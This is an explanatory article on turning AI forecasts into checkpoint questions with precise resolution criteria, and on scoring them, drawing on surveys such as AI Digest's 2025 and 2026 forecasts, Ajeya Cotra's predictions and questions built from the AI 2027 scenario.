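# Scoring published AI forecasts with end-of-horizon checkpoint questions

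## What a checkpoint question is and why AI forecasts need them

A checkpoint question is a question with a definite answer at a stated date, used to test a broader forecast. Forecasts about artificial intelligence include predictions company executives make in interviews, month-by-month scenarios written by research groups, and numerical estimates collected from hundreds of people in surveys. Most cover a fixed period, called the horizon. When that period ends, it is often impossible to tell whether the forecast was right, because its wording fits several different outcomes.

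Suppose someone wrote in December 2024 that "AI agents will transform software work by the end of next year". (An AI agent is a program that carries out a task of many steps with little supervision.) In January 2026 two readers check the forecast. One points to Claude Code, a coding agent from the company Anthropic, which by September 2025 was earning money at a rate of more than $500 million a year. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) cites this figure when it rates a very similar prediction, that agents were beginning to transform their professions, as "fairly accurate". The other reader points to a randomised trial by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, in which experienced programmers were 19% slower with AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20% faster (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and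 Scenario Analysis*, 2026). Both readers have their facts right, but they disagree about what "transform" means, and no further fact about 2025 will settle that.

A forecast with a number and a deadline can still be hard to score. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that in three to six months AI would be writing 90% of the code. Fore's *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming* (2025) reported this as 90% of all code produced. On that reading the prediction failed badly. When The Information asked Anthropic's own chatbot about it after the six months were up, the chatbot gave it an F and estimated that AI generated about 40% of all code. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* (2025) more charitably takes Amodei to have meant only Anthropic's code, but whether he was right still depends on what counts as code.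 It estimates that AI wrote about 50% of the lines that engineers merged into a shared code base, and closer to 90% if every useful script counts, including those run only once. These estimates rest on public remarks and private conversations, since Anthropic had published no count. Amodei called the prediction "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then narrowed that to many of its teams.

Vague wording can also protect forecasters from being proved wrong. Philip Tetlock, who has studied forecasting for decades, complained at a June 2026 conference about phrases like "a distinct possibility", which can mean anything from a 20% to an 80% chance. In Harvard Kennedy School's *How should policymakers use forecasting?* (2026), he says that a high-status expert who gives a number gains nothing at best, and more often risks losing face. Carlini (2024), in *You should forecast the future of AI*, notes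 that people do the same when they talk about AI. They will say that AIs will be as smart as PhDs, but not that an AI system will pass the PhD qualifying exam at Berkeley, because the second claim could turn out to be false.

### The parts of a checkpoint question

One checkpoint question for the claim about software work is "Will any AI system have scored at least 85% on SWE-bench Verified by 31 December 2025?" SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark (a standard test for AI systems) made up of 500 problems from real software projects. The full version of the question has six parts.

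| Part | In this example |
| --- | --- |
| Quantity or event | The highest score of any AI system on SWE-bench Verified |
| Threshold | 85% |
| Date | 31 December 2025, 23:59 UTC |
| Resolution criteria: the written rules for what counts as each answer | Yes if a system solved 425 or more of the 500 problems, with one attempt at each and no human help, and the result was public by the date; otherwise no |
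| Resolution source: where the answer comes from | The benchmark's public leaderboard or, for a system missing from it, the developer's release announcement |
| Resolver: who decides the answer | A named person with no forecast at stake |

The answer was no. The best score at the end of 2025 was 80.9%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*. Our two readers would both have to accept that, however they interpret "transform". They could still reasonably disagree about how relevant a test of small Python repairs is to a whole profession, but that is a separate question.

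A question that asks for a number needs no threshold. Metaculus' *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey*, for example, asks for the sum of the publicly reported annualised revenues of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI by 31 December 2025, in billions of dollars. The words "publicly reported" rule out private estimates.

Many questions go wrong because the verb is ambiguous. FutureSearch's *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up* gives the example "Will Waymo expand to London?", where "expand" could mean a press release, a testing permit or a paying passenger, which could come months apart. Astral Codex Ten's *Suggest Questions For Metaculus/ACX Forecasting Contest* starts with "Will Congress do a good job?" and replaces it with whether Congress's approval rating will be above 40% on 1 December 2026, according to a named source. An approval rating is a poor measure of how well Congress does its job, but people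 can look it up.

Metaculus, a forecasting platform that has run thousands of such questions, compares resolution criteria to a legal contract. Readers should be able to agree, before and after the event, on whether an outcome satisfies the terms. If two careful readers reasonably interpret the criteria differently, one of them will probably get a bad score without having forecast badly. The platform's rules even set a default time zone, UTC, which applies unless the question's author names another.

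### Ways of stating a forecast

The answer to a checkpoint question is a plain fact. The forecast that people compare with it can take several forms:

- A point forecast is a single predicted value with no statement of uncertainty: "The best SWE-bench Verified score at the end of 2025 will be 88%."
- A probability is a number from 0% to 100% for how likely an event is: "There is a 30% chance that OpenAI will raise its rating of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high in 2025."
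- A credible interval is a range that the forecaster expects to contain the true value with a stated probability: "I am 80% sure that the three companies' combined revenue will be between $10 billion and $25 billion."

The 88% and the 30% are real median answers from a survey of 421 people that the group AI Digest ran at the end of 2024. The interval is made up, and it would have missed the actual revenue of $30.4 billion.

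Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, 71 of the 100 events she called 70% likely happen. Calibration has no clear meaning for a single forecast.

### Questions fixed in advance and questions written afterwards

The stated purpose of AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey* was "pre-registering" expectations, so that people could make better sense of whatever progress followed. Respondents and organisers settled on the same questions before anyone knew the answers. Most published forecasts are essays, interviews and scenarios, so a reviewer (whoever later collects the forecasts and answers and publishes a score) has to turn the prose into questions after the fact.

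Someone reviewing a published forecast has a good deal of freedom, starting with what to count as a prediction. The inventor Ray Kurzweil published *The Age of Spiritual Machines* in 1999. In his own tally, reprinted in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*, he rated 89 of 108 predictions "entirely correct" and another 13 "essentially correct". For *Assessing Kurzweil*, an outside review by nine volunteers, the organiser split the same book into 172 statements. The volunteers found slightly more than 10% of these impossible to decide, and the *Assessing Kurzweil* results post calls Kurzweil's self-assessment very poor.

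The reviewer also chooses how to interpret the forecast. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, an essay predicting human-level AI by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) gives eight verdicts on the essay. Only one is "Wrong", for the claim that open-source AI would fade, and the scorecard's author acknowledges that this verdict depends on how the claim is read. On a narrower reading, that the very best models would stay proprietary, the claim was still true.

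A forecast can also leave its threshold for success undefined. The State of AI Report, an annual review that makes predictions and grades them a year later, predicted that challengers would fail to make "any meaningful dent" in Nvidia's market position. It graded the prediction as correct because competitors had failed to take "significant share". That is probably right, but neither "meaningful" nor "significant" was defined. The AI 2027 scenario said that companies would update their models "frequently", and the AI Futures Project, which wrote it, later graded its own work. A reader who had pictured daily or weekly retraining made a similar complaint to the project.

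All of this can happen in good faith, because the reviewer makes each of these choices knowing how things turned out. Tetlock's warning about hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as having been predictable all along, applies to reviewers too. A forecaster who fixed the questions beforehand can no longer make those choices once the outcome is known.

Questions written afterwards are better than none, and for most texts they are the only kind available. Reviewers can limit their own discretion somewhat by stating their criteria. The *Situational Awareness* scorecard lists what evidence would change each verdict. For example, one "Wrong" verdict would return to "Open" if open models fall more than about 18 months behind for two generations running. Redwood Research specifies which code it counts and which it excludes. An outsider can also write the questions after the forecast appears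 but before the horizon ends. The outsider still chooses which claims to test, but loses most of the benefit of hindsight.

### The life of a scored forecast

A forecast that gets scored goes through six steps. AI Digest's survey is a convenient example because its organisers documented nearly all of them.

1. Publish. The forecaster puts out the forecast with a date on it, and then leaves the text alone. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who in January 2018 made dated predictions running to 2050, is strict about this: Brooks (2019), in *Predictions Scorecard*, adds a column of updates each year and does not touch the original post, typos included.
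2. Fix the questions. For an essay this comes after publication. For a survey it comes first, since people need something to answer. AI Digest took answers from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, as *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* (2025) relates. In the middle of that window OpenAI announced its o3 model, and the best known SWE-bench Verified score jumped from 55.0% to 71.7%. Late respondents therefore had an easier job, and the rankings show separately how people placed among those who answered before o3 and those who answered after. Every forecast needs its own date.
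3. Wait. Reviewers may publish an interim check, as AI Digest did during 2025, but the questions stay as they are.
4. Establish the answers. The resolver goes to the resolution source and applies the criteria. Sometimes they no longer yield an answer. One survey question was about OpenAI's risk rating for persuasion, and in April 2025 OpenAI dropped that category. This made it a void question, one that drops out of the scoring. It is not a rare accident: Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, put the historical rate at about 8% of questions on Metaculus.
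5. Score. A formula, ideally one that the reviewer chose beforehand, turns each pair of forecast and answer into a number. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project chose the survey's scoring method and also had charge of its resolutions. Lifland had made forecasts too, and committed to staying anonymous on the leaderboard for that reason, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.
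6. Report. The reviewer publishes the results, including the misses and the void questions. Epoch AI listed all eleven questions with the median forecast and the outcome for each.

### Why one outcome gives little evidence about one probability

The survey's median respondent gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk rating to high. OpenAI did raise it, but that does not show the forecast was wrong, because things with a 30% chance happen three times in ten. The forecast would not have been shown to be right if the rating had stayed at medium, either. Checking the 30% directly would require running 2025 many times and counting how often OpenAI raised the rating, which is impossible.

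Bosse and colleagues describe the ideal answer to a forecasting question as a probability, from which we observe only a single draw. Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 70% chance, another gives it 60%, and you initially think either figure is equally likely to be the right one. If the event happens, your confidence in the first forecaster should rise from 50% to about 54%, because the event was 0.7/0.6, or about 1.17, times as likely if the first forecaster's figure was right. Reliably telling which forecaster is better therefore takes many questions.

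Extreme forecasts risk more on each question. If one person gives an event a 1% chance, another gives it 50%, and the event happens, the evidence favours the second forecast by 50 to 1. A single question can prove a forecaster who says "certainly" or "never" wrong, which may be part of why so few of them state their forecasts in a form that can be checked.

Point forecasts are harder to judge than they look. The size of the miss is visible, but the forecast doesn't show how much that miss should surprise its author. The median forecast for the three companies' revenue was $16 billion, little more than half the true figure. That outcome would be unremarkable if $16 billion were the middle of a range from $5 billion to $50 billion, but a serious failure if the range were $14 billion to $18 billion.

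### Why judge at the end, and what to ask on the way

The last day of the horizon is the natural time to judge a forecast, because the forecaster agreed to that date. Judging earlier introduces a bias when the question is whether something will happen by a deadline. A yes can become final at any point, but a no becomes final only when time runs out. Before the deadline, all the settled questions of this kind are therefore yeses, and scoring only those favors forecasters who predicted that a lot would happen. The *Situational Awareness* scorecard avoids this by leaving four of the eight predictions ungraded, including human-level AI by 2027, which had 18 months to go.

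Judging late has the opposite problem, because a prediction of fast progress may eventually come true and a late reviewer can miss the delay. About seven months after Amodei's remark, Redwood Research guessed that a reasonable version of the 90% prediction would take 9 to 15 months in total. A reviewer who checked only after 15 months might well find that the 90% level had been reached and record a success, even though the forecast was for three to six months.

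For the largest AI forecasts, though, the end may be decades off. Much of the argument is about artificial general intelligence (AGI). In a review of the field for the research organisation RAND, Sarma and colleagues define AGI mainly as systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. The single-observation problem is worst here, because AGI's arrival would be a one-time event that has not happened yet, so nobody has a record of resolved forecasts about it. Sarma and colleagues propose holding frequent forecasting tournaments on milestones 6 to 24 months away and tracking who gets them right, so that those people's forecasts can eventually count for more on the distant questions. An earlier tournament, which the US intelligence research agency IARPA sponsored from 2011 to 2015, showed that systematic scoring can pick out people and methods that do much better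 than simple baselines.

Milestone questions have already revealed errors in AI forecasts. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was mainly about long-run dangers, but 38 of its near-term questions have now resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports that superforecasters (people with an exceptional record in earlier tournaments) had given probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1% to the scores that AI systems reached on three benchmarks. Domain experts had given 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%. Both groups underestimated progress on these benchmarks, superforecasters by more. Sarma and colleagues describe a similar exercise from 2021 to 2023, in which questions that resolved along the way showed that machine-learning researchers had improved their calibration by the second year while superforecasters continued to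 underestimate progress.

Intermediate questions can also test the path a forecast lays out, rather than the forecaster. In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk (FRI)*, two groups, one worried about AI catastrophe and one not, looked for questions, mostly resolving by 2030, whose answers would most change their views about 2100. This standard is demanding because many questions that are easy to resolve would change nobody's mind.

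The RAND review itself raises the weak point in the case for milestones. A forecaster may be well calibrated on whether a model will pass a given score next year but poorly calibrated on when machines will match people in general, and how to carry weights from the first kind of question over to the second is still an open problem. I think milestones are still worth asking about, if only because a forecaster whose one-year forecasts keep missing has given no reason to trust their twenty-year ones.

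## Turning a trend forecast into a set of questions

A trend forecast usually makes several claims in a few sentences. For example, a forecast from January 2026 might read, "This year AI agents will handle much longer jobs, the money will follow, and the public will start to worry." The claims are about what AI can do, what it earns and what people think of it, and any of these could be false even if the others are true. To test the forecast, someone has to list the claims, choose which ones to turn into questions, and find something to measure for each.

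Other forecasts contain too few specific predictions to turn into a list of questions. Anthropic, for example, has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives the company some credit for this, but notes that a more precise prediction, accompanied by intermediate ones, would have been better. It therefore supplies its own definition of "powerful AI" so that the prediction can be shown to be false, and estimates a chance of about 6% that it will come true.

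### Choosing the claims

A claim that everyone accepts makes a poor question. If optimists and sceptics both expect revenue to rise, a rise favours neither. Claims are useful when the two sides give them different odds, but such claims can be hard to find.

About half of AI Digest's 2025 survey covered benchmarks related to AI research and development. That suits a test of the worldview behind AI 2027, in which AI systems automate AI research and capabilities then surge. But Epoch AI points out that people who think human-level AI is decades away won't necessarily forecast lower scores, because they may think the scores mean less. It says that how much the scores mean is a crucial difference between Eli Lifland, whose median date for AGI was around 2031, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, who has argued that AGI is several decades away. No benchmark score can settle that disagreement,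 but revenue or the speed of research inside AI companies comes closer.

The questions should also differ from one another. Bosse and colleagues want a diverse question set partly because correlated questions provide less information. If one better model raises five benchmark scores at once, five correct forecasts of those scores are much weaker evidence than five correct forecasts on independent questions.

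### Finding a quantity

METR's time horizon is the obvious measure of "much longer jobs". METR rates the difficulty of a software task by how long a human expert takes to complete it. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR's statistical fit predicts the model will succeed half the time. In January 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 held the record, at 4 hours 49 minutes.

A question about time horizons has to state the success rate. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster who now works at METR, gave a median of 24 hours for the record horizon at the end of 2026 on the blog Planned Obsolescence. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. Cotra's figure is about seven times the experts', but the institute asked about the 80% horizon, which is much shorter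 for any given model than the one Cotra forecast because it requires more reliable success. In April 2026 the record 80% horizon was 1.5 hours.

"The money" needs the same care. Annualised revenue is one month's revenue times twelve, so a fast-growing company's annualised figure for December is far above what it earned during the year. Cotra forecast about $17 billion for the 2025 survey's revenue question, and the answer was over $30 billion. She later found that she had misread the question as asking for the year's total, which was roughly $17 billion. But she doesn't attribute her low forecast to the misreading, because she had probably multiplied the survey's annualised baseline by a growth rate. Epoch AI checked 33 respondents' written reasons for the same confusion. Nine respondents clearly used annualised revenue and two clearly used the full year's, while the other 22 were too vague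 to tell. Defining revenue correctly in the question evidently doesn't ensure that people forecast the right figure.

To measure public worry, both Cotra and the 2025 survey used Gallup's monthly poll on the country's most important problem. Cotra calls the share of people who name technology "a bit of an awkward metric". She would rather track AI's rank among all issues, but knew of no regular poll that did so. The 2026 survey has a question based on YouGov polls. Manifold's *What will be the net sentiment on AI benefits vs drawbacks* gives the calculation, which subtracts the people who think AI's drawbacks greatly or somewhat outweigh its benefits from those who think the reverse. It also lists which wordings of the poll count, since pollsters change their phrasing.

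### Fixing the date and the source

Cotra's forecasts end at 11:59 pm Pacific time on 31 December 2026 (7:59 am UTC on 1 January 2027). Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist* requires absolute dates like this one. A phrase such as "in the next 100 years" becomes hard to interpret once people forget when the author wrote it.

The question must also specify what has to happen by the deadline. Suppose a company releases a model on 20 December and METR publishes its time horizon in mid-January. Cotra is forecasting the longest horizon *reported* by the deadline, so this model would not count. The 2026 survey has a more flexible rule, given in the question *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* on Manifold, a site where people bet mostly play money on forecasts. The question's resolver may include a model released in 2026 and evaluated later if the delay gave it no unfair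 advantage.

The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* is an example of a question that specifies its source precisely. It asks about models trained with at least 10²⁷ arithmetic operations before 1 June 2027. The criteria specify which column of Epoch AI's model database to sort by, which country filter to set, and the latest admissible publication date. If a developer does not disclose the amount of computing used, the administrators wait for Epoch AI's estimate.

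The question writer next chooses whether to ask what a source will report or what will be true. Metaculus assumes that a question is about the truth unless the writer says otherwise, and its checklist for such questions includes fallback sources. For a benchmark score, a developer's announcement can replace a leaderboard that has gone offline. Only OpenAI can issue an OpenAI risk rating, so there was no substitute when it stopped rating persuasion.

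Missing data is a common reason for void questions. When an expert checked 100 of the machine-written questions that Bosse and colleagues generated, three had to be dropped. A US government shutdown had interrupted data collection for one, and the sources named in the criteria for the other two did not publish the required figures. A question writer can usually catch the second problem by looking up the current value before the question opens.

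A source can also remain available while its contents change. Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* has a rule for this. The index combines 37 benchmarks, and the resolver uses the latest official scores but may adjust them or void the question if the scores no longer mean the same thing.

### How questions fail

A question can have a date, a threshold and a source and still be bad. Work on a free database of 76 questions about AI progress repeatedly turned up the same faults, both in other people's questions and in many of the compilers' own.

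The most familiar problem is ambiguity. One example is the question "When will there be a superhuman Angry Birds agent using no hardcoded knowledge?" Two honest resolvers could disagree about whether a program with the laws of motion built in has hardcoded knowledge.

A question can have clear terms and still be underspecified because it leaves out a case. Suppose the answer is yes if a reputable journal article finds that commercial speech recognition makes fewer errors than people. If an article finds that this is true for recordings of personnel meetings but false for most other speech, the criteria don't determine whether the answer is yes.

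A spurious resolution occurs when an event fits a question's wording but is unrelated to the author's concern. For example, if the US government took over General Motors to rescue car manufacturing, "Will an AI lab have been nationalized by 2024?" would resolve yes because the company had a research division working on self-driving cars.

A question can also resolve through a trivial pathway, where the answer depends mostly on something other than the development of interest. For example, a question might ask whether the computing used in the largest AI experiment will fail to grow 32-fold over some two-year period. It could resolve yes because nobody happened to run a very large experiment in those years. The 2025 survey had a milder case in its question on Cybench, a benchmark of tasks from professional hacking contests. According to Epoch AI, many respondents thought that companies would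 be reluctant to publish high scores for fear of scrutiny, so their forecasts reflected companies' publicity decisions as well as the models' hacking skills.

A badly chosen threshold can make the answer depend on an unusual case. For example, machines might be able to do 99.999% of jobs long before they can do 100%, because of one obscure craft.

Finally, some questions reward people for misreporting their beliefs. One example is "Will AI kill everyone by 2030?" Forecasts on this question can be scored only if the answer is no, because otherwise nobody would be left to score them. Someone who believes the probability is 20% would therefore get the best score by forecasting the lowest number allowed.

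### Metaculus's drafting rules

Many of the rules in Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* and its checklist guard against these faults:

- Leave the resolver as little discretion as possible. Define the terms, even pedantically, and say how plausible edge cases resolve.
- Make the headline claim neither more nor less than the criteria.
- Don't let the answer depend on whether someone says particular words, unless they are formal terms. People under pressure choose vague ones.
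- State units exactly, and adjust prices for inflation if the date is ten or more years away.
- For numerical questions, choose a range that the true value is very unlikely to fall outside, but no wider. Leave the ends open if there is even a small chance that it will.
- Avoid changing a question once it has opened, because people have already forecast on the old wording.
- Avoid questions that would take staff more than about 15 minutes to resolve, unless they are important enough.

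The time limit is tight, given that the expert who resolved the machine-written questions for Bosse and colleagues took 13 minutes on average, with AI help. Metaculus has made an exception to the rule about particular words by hosting a question on whether a major AI lab would *claim* in 2025 to have developed AGI. An OpenAI risk rating of "High" is a safer basis for a question because OpenAI has published a definition of it.

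As a last check, Metaculus recommends Tetlock's clairvoyance test, which a question passes if someone who could see the future would be able to answer it. "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?" fails, because a clairvoyant who watched everything the AI did would still not know which goals count as supplied. Metaculus recommends replacing such a question with several narrower ones. In place of "Will the US decline as a world power?", it suggests asking about the country's rank by GDP, the dollar's status as a reserve currency and the size of the public debt.

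### Clean questions and important ones

A narrow question with unambiguous criteria can still produce the wrong answer to the question people care about. The prediction exchange Tradesports once ran a contract on whether North Korea would launch a missile that left the country's airspace, with the US Department of Defense as the confirming source. North Korea launched such a missile, but the department would not discuss airspace, which it considered a matter of national security, so the exchange settled the contract as "no".

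A panel of experts can bring the answer to a question closer to what its author meant to ask. For example, the 76-question database includes the question of whether a neural network will score at least 70% on a high-school mathematics exam by 2021. The answer is yes if there is a credible report of such a score on a set of problems DeepMind used in a 2019 paper, or if a council of experts judges it 95% likely that a competent lab could build such a model if it tried. The council can also accept an equally impressive result on a different test. The answer then doesn't depend on whether any lab runs the exam, but forecasters also have to predict the council's opinion.

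*AI safety forecasting questions*, a long list commissioned by the funder Open Philanthropy, relies heavily on such a "resolution council". It marks which questions would suit a forecasting tournament and which may be impossible to resolve. One of its most important questions is what fraction of labour AI will automate. To answer it, the resolver estimates how many fewer hours people would have to work in the later year to produce what they produced in 2023, or a close substitute. According to the list, this might need a small research project. The estimate would measure AI's effect on work better than any benchmark, but a resolver is very unlikely to finish it in 15 minutes.

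A reviewer can use both kinds of question but should report their scores separately, so that readers can tell whether a good score came from a leaderboard or from a sympathetic panel.

### A threshold or a number

Questions about FrontierMath, a benchmark of extremely hard mathematics problems, have taken several forms. Metaculus' *Will a large language model (LLM) solve ≥ 40% of FrontierMath questions* (2025) set a threshold and a deadline of 15 May 2025. Fourteen forecasters together gave "yes" an 18% chance, and the question resolved no. The AI Digest survey asked for the best score at the end of the year. Manifold offered ranges to bet on.

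A yes/no question needs a threshold on which the forecasters clearly disagree. Suppose an optimist gives a 70% chance that the best score will reach 40%, and a sceptic gives 30%. A yes favours the optimist by 70 to 30, or 2.3 to 1, and a no favours the sceptic by the same ratio. If the threshold were 95% instead, the optimist might say 2% and the sceptic 1%. The answer would almost certainly be no, which would barely separate them, favouring the sceptic by only 99 to 98. A threshold of 3% would have the same problem, because both would be nearly certain of a yes.

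Manifold's market *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* had this problem. It divided scores from 2% to 30% into four ranges and put everything above 30% in one final range. That was sensible when the best score was 2%, but within weeks OpenAI announced about 25% for its o3 model. Traders eventually gave the top range an 89% probability, which does not distinguish a score of 31% from a perfect one. Manifold had to open a second market with dividing lines at 35%, 40%, 45%, 50% and 65%.

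Asking for a number avoids this, and a credible interval provides the probabilities for many threshold questions at once. Cotra's 20th percentile for METR's 50% horizon is 15 hours, her median is 24, and her 80th percentile is roughly 40. She therefore gives about an 80% chance of at least 15 hours, 50% of at least 24, and 20% of at least 40.

The drawback is that somebody must establish the number, and a small dispute can move it. The survey's FrontierMath question excluded any result that used more computing than a human's wages for the same work would buy. A trader on Manifold asked how o3 would count under that rule. OpenAI had not said what its result cost, so the organisers had to estimate:

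| Cost per problem | For a score of 8% | For a score of 25% | Score at which AI and human costs meet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human | $200 | $1,000 | – |
| o3, first estimate | $20 | $10,000 | about 16% |
| o3, revised estimate | $7 | $1,200 | about 24% |

The last column shows the score at which the o3 cost line crosses the human one, with each line drawn through a pair of costs on a logarithmic scale. Below that score, o3 is cheaper than a person, so its result counts. The estimate changed mainly because the organisers decided that a remark by an Epoch AI employee had probably referred to the total cost rather than the cost per problem. Both estimates give a no for a question with a 40% threshold, but with a 20% threshold the answer would have depended on how that remark was interpreted.

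Forecasters can also give a date. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take an expert eight hours or more. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. Date questions make it easy to compare groups, but at any earlier checkpoint the only possible answers are the year it happened or "not yet".

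### The AI 2025 survey and its successor

AI Digest's 2025 survey had eleven forecasting questions, all optional. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025), in *AI 2025 Forecasts*, give the full wording. These were the subjects, with the level when the survey opened:

| Question about the end of 2025 | Starting level |
| --- | --- |
| Best score on RE-Bench, seven open-ended machine-learning tasks | 0.61 (an engineer's reference solution scores 1) |
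| Best score on SWE-bench Verified | 55% |
| Best score on Cybench | 35% |
| Best score on OSWorld, 369 everyday computer tasks | 24.5% |
| Best score on FrontierMath | 2% |
| OpenAI cybersecurity risk rating of medium or higher? | Low |
| OpenAI chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk rating of high or higher? | Medium |
| OpenAI persuasion risk rating of high or higher? | Medium |
| OpenAI model autonomy risk rating of medium or higher? | Low |
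| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion |
| Share of Americans naming technology as the top problem | Under 0.5% |

Whether a result counted often depended on the detailed rules. OpenAI's 71.7% for o3 on SWE-bench Verified did not count because, as Binksmith and colleagues explain, it was the best of five attempts. A working engineer can't submit five fixes and use hidden tests to pick the best one. But on RE-Bench, the organisers accepted a result in which Claude made 128 attempts at each task, because the whole run cost less than paying a person to do equivalent work.

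Organisers also could not ensure that evaluators ran every task a question specified. The RE-Bench question specified the original seven tasks, but Epoch AI notes that the evaluation behind the final answer covered only five. The Cybench question specified the 40 tasks in the August 2024 paper, but Anthropic had reimplemented only 39, of which Claude Opus 4.5 solved 32.

Some of the starting levels were also out of date. The organisers told respondents that the Cybench level was 35%, unaware that the US government's AI safety institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. The revenue baseline of $4.7 billion used an OpenAI figure from August 2024. Epoch AI now estimates that combined revenue was about $6.4 billion at the end of that year, so anyone who applied a growth rate to the baseline started more than a quarter too low.

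The revenue question named three companies so that nobody would have to separate AI income from the rest of a large business like Google's. After xAI bought the social network X, Binksmith and colleagues said they would estimate xAI's AI-related revenue, which meant making the same kind of separation on a smaller scale.

The 2026 survey, which the AI Futures Project ran with AI Digest until 25 January 2026, covers benchmark scores, revenue, public opinion and uplift, meaning how much people gain from using AI. Its METR question is more elaborate than any question in the 2025 set. Respondents forecast how many months the 50% time horizon takes to double. The resolver takes the models that set a new record on release during the twelve months up to the latest record, plots the logarithm of their horizons against time, and fits a straight line. The doubling time is ln 2 divided by the slope.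 One trader on Manifold calculated that if METR had published nothing after Claude Opus 4.6, the line would have run through seven models and given a doubling time of 3.7 months.

The fitted line makes the answer less sensitive to one lucky measurement in December, but it also makes the question harder to understand. Another trader needed several rounds of help to turn an expected horizon into a doubling time. As a rough guide, growth from 4 hours 49 minutes to Cotra's 24 hours over a year is a fivefold increase, or 2.3 doublings, which is one every 5.2 months. The fitted doubling time could still be quite different, because it depends on when during the year the records were set.

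### Ajeya Cotra's forecasts for 2026

Cotra had answered the 2025 survey on 13 December 2024, which gave her something definite to review a year later. She had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue. Her impression was that in earlier years she had made the opposite mistakes, but she had registered no clear predictions and so could not check. On Planned Obsolescence she then published forecasts for 2026, beginning with five quantities:

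| Quantity | When she wrote | 20th percentile | Median | 80th percentile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR 50% time horizon | 4h49m | 15 hours | 24 hours | About 40 hours |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 154 | – | 169 | – |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $30.5 billion | $60 billion | $110 billion | $300 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top problem | 1% | 1% | 2% | 7% |
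| Optimists about AI minus pessimists | +4.4 points | −10 | +4 | +8 |

Cotra's index forecast almost exactly continues the trend, in which the top score had been rising by 15.5 points a year. Her 80th percentile for the time horizon is that it will be too long for METR to bound accurately, and 40 hours is her guess at the true value. Measuring even a 24-hour horizon would require new tasks, which would change the task mix somewhat. She says she is "not thinking too hard about that now", so the forecast has no rule for what happens if METR can't give a figure at the end of the year.

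In each of five areas, she also names one task that AI will probably manage by the deadline and a harder one that it probably won't, with about 80% confidence in each prediction. For example, AI should be able to organise a child's birthday party for about 20 guests, but not a wedding for 100. It should solve the hardest problem of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, but not write a publishable paper for a top mathematics or theoretical computer science venue from scratch. Pairing the tasks is a good design because, even if both predictions come true, the results show that the limit of AI's ability in each area lies between the two tasks.

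The questions are worded more loosely than a benchmark would be. The one about a birthday party lists the duties involved, from invitations to dietary restrictions, while the "decent" visual novel has to match the "trashiest" ones that still sell on the games store Steam. If a test would be too expensive to run, Cotra will rely on the judgement of friends who understand current AI. She sets no exact computing budget but has in mind roughly what a person would charge for the same job.

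Cotra's 10% forecast for nearly full automation of AI research is even harder to check. It comes true if the leading AI company could fire all its technical staff and see its progress on relevant benchmarks slow by less than 25%. She calls the 25% "pretty arbitrary". A bigger problem is that no company is likely to try this, so even someone who could see the future would have to guess whether the forecast had come true.

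Ten months before the deadline, Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) reported that its author's forecasts for software engineering already felt "much too conservative". The error was noticeable because she had published numbers, whereas a prediction of "much longer" tasks would have seemed correct.

### Questions drawn from AI 2027

The AI 2027 scenario follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, as AI agents start to automate AI research in 2027. *Forecast AI 2027* (ChristianWilliams, 2025) announced a Metaculus series that turns parts of the scenario into questions. It was published on 12 June 2025, when most of the story was still in the future. The questions cover AI capabilities, the race between the US and China, and government oversight. The scenario's authors gave input on the questions, and Metaculus invited readers to suggest more. Metaculus lists 16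 questions in the series.

One of them, Metaculus' *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic have revenue of at least $100B* (2025), uses three real companies because OpenBrain is fictional. The question is whether any of them will reach that revenue in 2027. It opened on 11 June 2025, closes on 1 July 2027 and should resolve on 3 January 2028. By late October 2025, 141 forecasters together gave it a 54% chance.

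A Manifold user made a smaller set with less preparation. *Which "AI 2027" predictions will be right by Late 2026?* has five claims, several of which its creator had to clarify after betting began. The scenario projects annual revenue of $45 billion for OpenBrain in 2026. A trader asked whether this meant the total for the calendar year or the annualised figure at the end of the year. In October 2025 the creator chose the total, after rereading the scenario and consulting three chatbots. For the three companies in the 2025 survey, the annualised figure was nearly twice the total, so the choice could easily decide the answer.

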